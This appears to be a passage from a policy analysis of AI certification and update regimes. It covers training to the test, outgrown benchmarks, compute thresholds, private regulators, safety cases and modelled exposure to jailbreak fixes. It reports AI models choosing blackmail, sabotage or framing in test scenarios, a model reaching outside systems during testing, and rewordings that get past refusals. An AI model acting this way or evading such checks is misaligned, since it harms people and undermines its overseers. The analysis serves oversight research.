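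For example, the provider of a system that screens job applicants might plan to retrain it every three months and set limits on how far its accuracy may fall. Retraining within those limits would not require a new assessment, but using the system to decide which employees to dismiss would, because that changes its purpose. A customer who makes a substantial modification takes over the provider's duties, so a company that fine-tunes a system heavily may have to arrange the assessment itself.

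*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. This omission matters more in Europe than in the United States, where the FDA reviews every plan. Most providers of high-risk systems in the EU assess themselves, so a provider could write a very broad plan and then treat almost any change as foreseen, though European regulators could still object after the system was on sale. The American tax standard left a similar gap by not defining "significant change".

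Medical AI must also satisfy the EU's medical device rules, which have no direct equivalent of a "substantial modification", so the same update might need a new assessment under one law but not the other. Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet, so no cases show how strictly regulators will read the exception.

### Training to the test

A developer can improve a model's score on a test without making the model much safer in general. Kutasov and colleagues showed this by training copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material. They then measured how often each copy misbehaved in three fictional situations that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

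| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same situations, with better reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training Claude on situations like the test reduced its misbehaviour on the test, but not in separate automated audits that covered other kinds of situation. Another copy was trained on examples in which a person faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. These examples looked much less like the test, yet this copy scored just as well on it and did best in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that training directly on a test can be risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing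 it much.

Anthropic saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it had released. It trained the model on situations like the test, and the model almost never chose blackmail on the test. But in very different situations, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 would have met a legal requirement for a near-zero blackmail rate on this one test, and the result would not have revealed its worse behavior elsewhere.

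The models differ in other ways, so the test-like training may not explain the whole gap between them. All the evidence also comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own older models. But Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own training, and the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 support the same conclusion.

The researchers consider training directly on the tested behaviour sensible for narrow problems, such as a particular trick that gets a model to ignore its rules. But it makes the test result misleading when the few situations tested stand in for a much wider class of behaviour.

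Publishing a test can also make it outdated. For these experiments, Anthropic used models whose initial training had finished before it publicly described the blackmail test, so they could not have learned about the test from that description. A regulator using a published test on newer models could not assume this. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Tests that models have outgrown

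A test stops being informative when new models can do nearly everything in it. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. It still made mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions, but METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit.

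METR nevertheless judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on its own tests, earlier trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. That was a reasonable way to reach a judgement quickly, but an outside evaluator that can no longer measure a model's limits itself has to rely more on the developer, which weakens the main reason for having an outside evaluator.

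Anthropic had the same difficulty when its best tests of whether AI could automate research reached their ceiling, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog. In a November report for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

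Once models outgrow a test, its effect on licensing would depend on how the law used it. If models had to fail dangerous tasks to get approval, every new model might be refused, including those with good safeguards. If models had to pass a test of good behaviour that any developer could train for, every new model might be approved. In both cases the regulator would learn very little about each model from the test.

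### Safe because it is not capable enough

An approval can also go out of date because the reason for it no longer holds. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low. It argues first that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which presumably means skill at acting unnoticed. Its other claims rest on the company's training, tests and safeguards, but this first one weakens as models improve. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the assessment that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which limited how far they could check its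 evidence.

A simple model shows how quickly such a reason can expire. Suppose a developer's best model can complete tasks that take a person c hours, and the regulator thinks serious danger begins at C hours. If the length of task that new models can complete doubles every d months, the developer will reach the danger level after

T = d × log₂(C / c) months.

If a developer's AI can complete 8-hour tasks, the danger begins at 32-hour tasks, and the task length doubles every six months, the developer has a year before the AI reaches that point. If the doubling time falls to three months, the developer has six months, and a yearly review could come half a year too late. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows at what task length the danger would begin.

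A certificate for one fixed model would not expire in this way, although new tools can make the same weights more capable. The problem is greater when a certifier approves the developer's safety methods, which the developer then applies to each new model. Methods that were adequate for a weak model may fail with a strong one, and their success with the weak model is poor evidence of whether they will.

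The margin already appears to be shrinking. Anthropic raised its own rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post on its report. A separate review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed.

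### What a fixed rule might preserve

Three practices are likely candidates for lock-in because they are easy to write into law and to check. No AI rule has yet been shown to keep any of them in use after evaluators had something better, so lock-in is a forecast, but some of the weaknesses that would make it harmful have already been observed.

| Practice | Observed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | Training on similar cases improved a test score but not separate audits. METR's hardest tasks could not set an upper limit for a new model. | A law would keep a benchmark in use after evaluators had stopped trusting it. |
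| One compute threshold | A small amount of extra training changed a model's behaviour substantially. | More efficient training would let dangerous models stay below the threshold. |
| Yearly audits in place of constant monitoring | A gap in one of Anthropic's safeguards went unnoticed for eleven months. | Companies would prepare for the audit and neglect monitoring between audits. |

A compute threshold could fail in a second way if a law also used it to decide when a changed model needs a new evaluation. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. For an imaginary model with 100 billion weights, the 3 million tokens of ethical advice would take

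6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

That is about one 55-millionth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A rule that counted only operations would ignore this training, although similar training cut Sonnet 4's misbehaviour on the test from 22% to about 1%. The rule would also ignore the same amount of training if someone used it to make a model worse.

Thresholds are still a reasonable way to decide which developers to examine first, because a developer can calculate the computing power before training begins, when there is no model to test. But they are a poor measure of whether a particular change is safe.

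The evidence on yearly audits is more mixed. The safeguard with the eleven-month gap was a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. After finding the gap, Anthropic revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. If such a gap opens at a random point in the year, a yearly audit that checks for it will find it after six months on average. This is sooner than Anthropic found this one, so a yearly audit might well have helped. A monthly check would find the gap after about two weeks on average, and an automatic daily test would find it within a day.

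## Design choices for an AI agency, tested on one example

An agency that tests or licenses frontier models has to make seven design choices. The designers of earlier certification schemes had to make the same choices, and each one can lead the agency to repeat a failure of those schemes.

| Choice | Failure it could repeat | Design that avoids it | Cost of that design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the certificate covers | A one-line fix to OpenSSL would have cancelled its FIPS 140 certificate | Certify the service within limits that tests can check | A change can do harm that the tests miss |
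| Which changes need approval | Makers of voting machines needed approval even for Windows patches | Require approval only for changes that add abilities or relax a safeguard | Developers have a reason to describe risky changes as minor |
| Revision and expiry | The card industry kept 90-day password changes after NIST had rejected them | Review each requirement every year and give it an end date | Good rules can lapse, and developers have to keep adjusting |
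| Exceptions | Once Congress had repealed the waiver power, no agency could lawfully excuse itself from FIPS 140 | Let a named official grant written exceptions that end automatically | Some exceptions will be mistakes, and reviewing them takes staff |
| Who picks and pays the tester | Gujarat's auditors, whom the plants chose and paid, reported polluters as clean | Have the agency assign testers, pay them from a common fund and recheck their work | Developers lose control over who sees their secrets, and few testers have the skill |
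| Monitoring after release | Infineon's faulty key generator stayed in certified products for at least five years | Test the live service, collect incident reports and keep the power to suspend | Monitoring costs money all year and can expose users' conversations |
| Legal protection | Banks could defend a weak product by pointing to its evaluation | Treat a certificate as evidence of care that a court can reject | Developers have less reason to seek a certificate |

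Letting a developer tighten a safeguard or switch off a feature without asking permission costs almost nothing, so an agency should probably allow it whatever else it decides. Assigning testers costs much more and would meet more resistance.

### How recent AI rules make these choices

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. The developer does not need approval, so the rule should not delay an urgent fix for long, but it also does not stop a bad update. Which updates require a report depends largely on how officials interpret "substantially".

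China has gone further towards fixed tests. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) describes a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires developers to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions. In sample tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. An inspector can check these numbers easily, but a 95% refusal rate protects less than it seems to. If each rewording of a forbidden request had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 rewordings would have a 64% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). A test with persistent attackers would measure the real danger more closely, but it would cost more and need updating as their methods changed.

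It is hard to decide how often to revise such rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust but Verify* that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. They also expect California's first decisions about SB 53 to shape the state's approach for years.

Companies can at least revise their own rules quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI admitted that its safety rulebook was outdated and began rewriting it, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An agency would normally have to publish a proposal and take comments first. An end date on a rule would force the agency to start that work, but if the agency had lost its quorum, as the Election Assistance Commission has, it could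 not renew the rule, and a good rule could lapse. It might be better for an expired rule to stay in force but no longer block any method that an assessor finds at least as safe.

States have started with who is qualified to test AI systems. The advocacy group ARI argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, without outside verification, California might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. Illinois now requires yearly independent audits of major frontier developers. California's governor signed two laws on auditing in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

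Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the AI audits that the laws cover. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. This worry about lock-in is reasonable, although the association speaks for companies that might have to pay for the audits. A register can keep out incompetent auditors, but it does not by itself stop a developer from hiring the most lenient registered auditor.

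CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that deadlines for incident reports range from a flat 72 hours to tiered schemes. Tiers make sense because an agency needs to hear quickly about a danger it could still prevent. A 2025 version of SB 53 would have required a report to law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis.

### RAND's four models

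Mitch and colleagues used their lessons from other industries to outline four possible arrangements for AI, and rated each one by their own judgement.

| Model | Who has to take part | Who checks | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Developers of high-risk models | Government inspectors and penetration testers | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | An accredited assessor that the developer chooses | Medium | Medium |
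| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | An auditor that an industry consortium accredits | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | No common check | Low | Low |

All four concern protecting models from theft, misuse and tampering. They would not cover whether a model behaves well, so a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still release a model with poor judgement.

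None of the four seems likely to block an ordinary fix. Authorisation for federal use would last for a set period, such as two years, and the developer would need a reassessment after a major update. A small repair to a filter would presumably not count as a major update, though the plan does not define the term.

Under government standards, the developer would have to make repairs by a deadline, perhaps 30 days for a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. Fines for the worst violations could start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of yearly revenue. A company with $5 billion in revenue would reach that cap, $100 million, after 18 days. Further delay would not increase the fine, so the agency's power to suspend operations would then matter more than the fine.

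Industry certification has the advantage that the people who write the standards know the technology and can update them quickly. But developers that can leave the scheme at any time will not accept a demanding standard for long unless customers or insurers insist on it.

### Competing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (Clark works at Anthropic) want governments to set the outcomes and leave the methods to private regulators. The government would license several regulators, and every developer would have to hire one. A regulator that failed to produce the required outcomes would lose its licence. Since all regulators would have to achieve the same outcomes, they would compete on cost and convenience.

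One example is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government first announces the date by which developers must hire a licensed testing company. An expert group then judges whether each applicant's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is not vulnerable to state-of-the-art attacks of this kind. The group raises its demands as attacks improve, so the law does not specify a particular test.

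Having several regulators is a good defence against outdated methods, because they can use different tests at once, and a new regulator can enter the market with a better test without waiting for a committee to change the standard.

The proposal is weaker on the choice of tester, because each developer picks and pays its own regulator. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulators might help their clients cheat. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a warning about lax government oversight. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of the proposal, gives the government the job of setting the regulators' incentives. It also assumes that the government is strong enough to make every AI company work with a regulator.

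Two further problems are particularly serious for frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark note that a field with only two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of regulators. Outcomes are also hard to measure when the harm is rare. A government can compare regulators of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but it would learn almost nothing about which regulator had done its job from a year without a biological attack. The government would have to judge regulators by their tests, which brings back much of the expertise problem that the market was supposed to solve.

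### Certifiers that offer legal protection

Under a safe harbour, developers who choose to be certified gain protection from lawsuits. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have shielded certified developers from all tort claims (civil claims for harm) arising from the use of their systems. Private bodies licensed by the attorney general would have set the standards. StateScoop and Xinhua mention no such shield in their accounts of the version that became law.

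A full liability shield could cause lock-in by itself. Suppose a certified developer thinks of a safeguard that the certifier doesn't require. It would cost $10 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm to other people. If courts could make the developer pay for the harm, the developer would gain by adding the safeguard. With a full shield, it saves $10 million by leaving the safeguard out. Developers then have no financial reason to adopt better practices until the certifier requires them.

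Liability is also a limited incentive. In The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, Anton Leicht doubts that developers who expect their next model to transform the world are much afraid of lawsuits. Leicht's main objection is that private certifiers cannot stop a reckless release, because the threat of liability takes effect only after the harm.

In a discussion of the idea in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, one participant argued that firms tend to ignore risks large enough to bankrupt them. The participants also considered weaker forms of protection. Above a certain amount of harm, the certificate could create only a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which victims could try to rebut. Or a developer could lose its protection retroactively if the harm was bad enough for it to lose its certificate. Either version would give developers back some reason to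 take precautions beyond the certifier's list.

The state could also withdraw a bad certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every developer it had certified. This would give certifiers a strong reason to be careful, but it would also make officials reluctant to act, since withdrawing a licence would expose all the certifier's innocent clients to lawsuits.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. For an AI service, the top claim might be that the model will not help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. Two claims could support it, that a filter blocks nearly all such requests and that staff detect and stop repeated attempts. Test results and monitoring records would be the evidence.

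OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed the company's main protections from training to release as alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. A full safety case would have to show that these measures work.

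The method suits systems that change often. If someone gets past the filter, the developer has to repair one branch of the argument and check what else depended on it, but can leave the rest unchanged. The developer can also replace an old test with a better one without asking anyone to amend a standard.

The drawback is that each case needs a reviewer who can find its flaws. A developer writes its own case and will naturally choose evidence that supports it. Regulators can also accept an argument too easily, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX's alerting system. An agency should pay some reviewers specifically to argue against each case, and require the developer to list the observations that would prove it wrong.

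### A hole in a safeguard, ten days after approval

These proposals leave open how a developer's changes should reach users. Suppose an AI service refuses to help with cyberattacks, and ten days after its approval someone finds wording that gets around the refusal. The developer has a fix two days later. The agency could use one of four regimes:

- It approves each exact version after a 45-day review, as long as the notice in one of the Senate bills.
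- It has approved a plan in advance that lists permitted changes and the tests for them.
- It lets the developer install the fix first and report it within three days.
- It licenses the developer, which may then change its service freely, and inspects it every 90 days.

The comparison rests on these assumptions:

1. The model runs on the developer's own computers, so a fix reaches every user at once.
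2. The developer learns of the hole on day 10, and attackers can use it from then until the fix is live. The service stays on.
3. The fix works and does no harm.
4. The 45-day review starts as soon as the fix is ready. There is no queue, and the fix passes the first time.
5. The advance plan covers this kind of change, and its tests take one day.
6. Each day of exposure carries a 1% chance of serious misuse, a figure chosen for illustration. The chance over T days is then 1 − 0.99^T.

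| Regime | Wait after the fix is ready | Days of exposure | Chance of serious misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version, 45-day review | 45 days | 47 | 38% |
| Plan approved in advance | 1 day | 3 | 3% |
| Fix first, report after | None | 2 | 2% |
| Licensed developer, inspections | None | 2 | 2% |

The differences between the last three hardly matter, but the plan's result depends heavily on the fifth assumption. If one fix in five falls outside the plan and needs the full review, average exposure rises from 3 days to almost 12. That could easily happen, because attackers look for weaknesses that the developer did not foresee.

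The 45-day review does even worse if people keep finding holes. Suppose they find a new one every 30 days and the agency can review several fixes at once. Each hole stays open for 47 days, so the service has about 1.6 known holes on average. If fixes can be deployed before review, the service has a known hole on only two days in every 30.

The developer could switch off the affected feature until the agency approved the fix. That would end the exposure quickly, but honest users would lose the feature for about a month and a half. A developer that expected this might also be slower to admit finding a hole.

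### An update that makes the service less safe

Now suppose the developer releases an update to make the model faster, and without anyone noticing, the update also makes the model more willing to help with attacks. The developer's ordinary checks miss the change. Catching it now depends on the tests each regime requires, so the example needs further assumptions:

1. The agency's tests have a 70% chance of revealing the weakness. The plan's tests have only a 40% chance, because somebody wrote them for a short list of expected problems.
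2. A test that misses the weakness once will miss it every time.
3. The plan covers this update. The "fix first" rule covers all updates, and the agency finishes testing each one 45 days after receiving the report.
4. Inspectors run the agency's full tests. An update can come at any point in the 90-day cycle, so the next inspection is 45 days away on average.
5. Once anyone finds the weakness, the developer restores the old version the same day.
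6. If the tests miss it, an outside researcher finds it 180 days after release.

Under the exact-version rule, the agency has a 70% chance of catching the update before release, so the average exposure is 0.3 × 180, or 54 days. Under "fix first", the agency can catch it only on day 48, so the average is 0.7 × 48 + 0.3 × 180, or about 88 days.

| Regime | When its tests can catch the update | Chance of catching it | Average days of exposure |
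|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version, 45-day review | Before release | 70% | 54 |
| Plan approved in advance | Before release | 40% | 108 |
| Fix first, report after | 48 days after release | 70% | 88 |
| Licensed developer, inspections | 45 days after release, on average | 70% | 86 |

The exact-version rule, which was the slowest regime for the repair, is now clearly the best. The advance plan looked nearly as good as the fastest regimes before, but it now does worst because nobody checks the update again after the plan's own narrow tests. Adding the 90-day inspections would cut the plan's average from 108 days to about 68, if the inspectors' tests also catch everything the plan's tests do.

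Even the exact-version rule leaves an average of 54 days of exposure, all from weaknesses that the agency's tests miss. An agency could reduce this without delaying any fix by rewarding outside researchers who find weaknesses. If researchers found them in 60 days instead of 180, average exposure would fall under every regime, to 18 days for exact versions, 36 for the plan, 52 for "fix first" and 50 for the licensed developer.

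The inspection figure holds only if inspectors test the model. Inspectors who only read the developer's documents would probably miss a weakness that the developer had missed.

### Choosing between the two errors

An agency can block a good change or let a bad one through, and a single rule for all changes makes it choose which error to make more often. Let a be the number of urgent holes in a year and b the number of unnoticed bad updates. The total days of exposure are then

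exact versions: 47a + 54b

fix first: 2a + 88b.

If a day with a bad update does as much harm as a day of exposure to an urgent hole, the exact-version rule is better only when bad updates are more than about 1.3 times as common as urgent holes. If it does ten times as much harm, the rule is better with as few as one bad update for every seven or eight urgent holes. Nobody has good figures for either rate, which is a reason to make developers report both.

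The agency can mostly avoid this choice by setting separate rules for urgent fixes and other model updates. The developer installs urgent fixes at once, and other updates wait for the 45-day review. The total becomes 2a + 54b, lower than under either single rule. This works because most repairs to a safeguard differ from the updates most likely to make a model dangerous.

Developers would also have a reason to use the fast route for other changes. If a quarter of the bad updates went through it, the average exposure from a bad update would rise from 54 days to about 62 days, still well below 88 days. The agency could limit abuse by reserving the route for changes that fix a specific reported vulnerability, add no tools and pass an automatic check for new abilities.

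The agency should also review each urgent fix afterwards. If it misses its deadline, the fix should stay in place, since removing it would reopen the vulnerability. Some urgent fixes will need something the fast route excludes, such as a newly trained model, so the agency would still need an official who can grant an exception within a day. FedRAMP's update stream has a similar gap for algorithms that are new to a module.

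The slow route would delay a safer model by 45 days, along with everything else. An agency could limit these delays by reserving full review for updates that give a model important new abilities, and using advance plans with later inspections for the rest.

OpenAI already uses a rule of this kind internally. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which triggered stronger safeguards (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). In a policy statement, the company also supports mandatory national requirements based on capabilities.

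A rule based on abilities applies according to what a model can do, whatever the developer calls the update. But at OpenAI, the company's leaders decide whether to accept its safety group's advice. An agency would need to run the ability tests itself or assign an independent tester, because the results determine whether a developer can release its model now or has to wait.

None of this helps much with published weights, because people who want to misuse the model can ignore the fix. So even a small update to published weights should go through the slower review before release.
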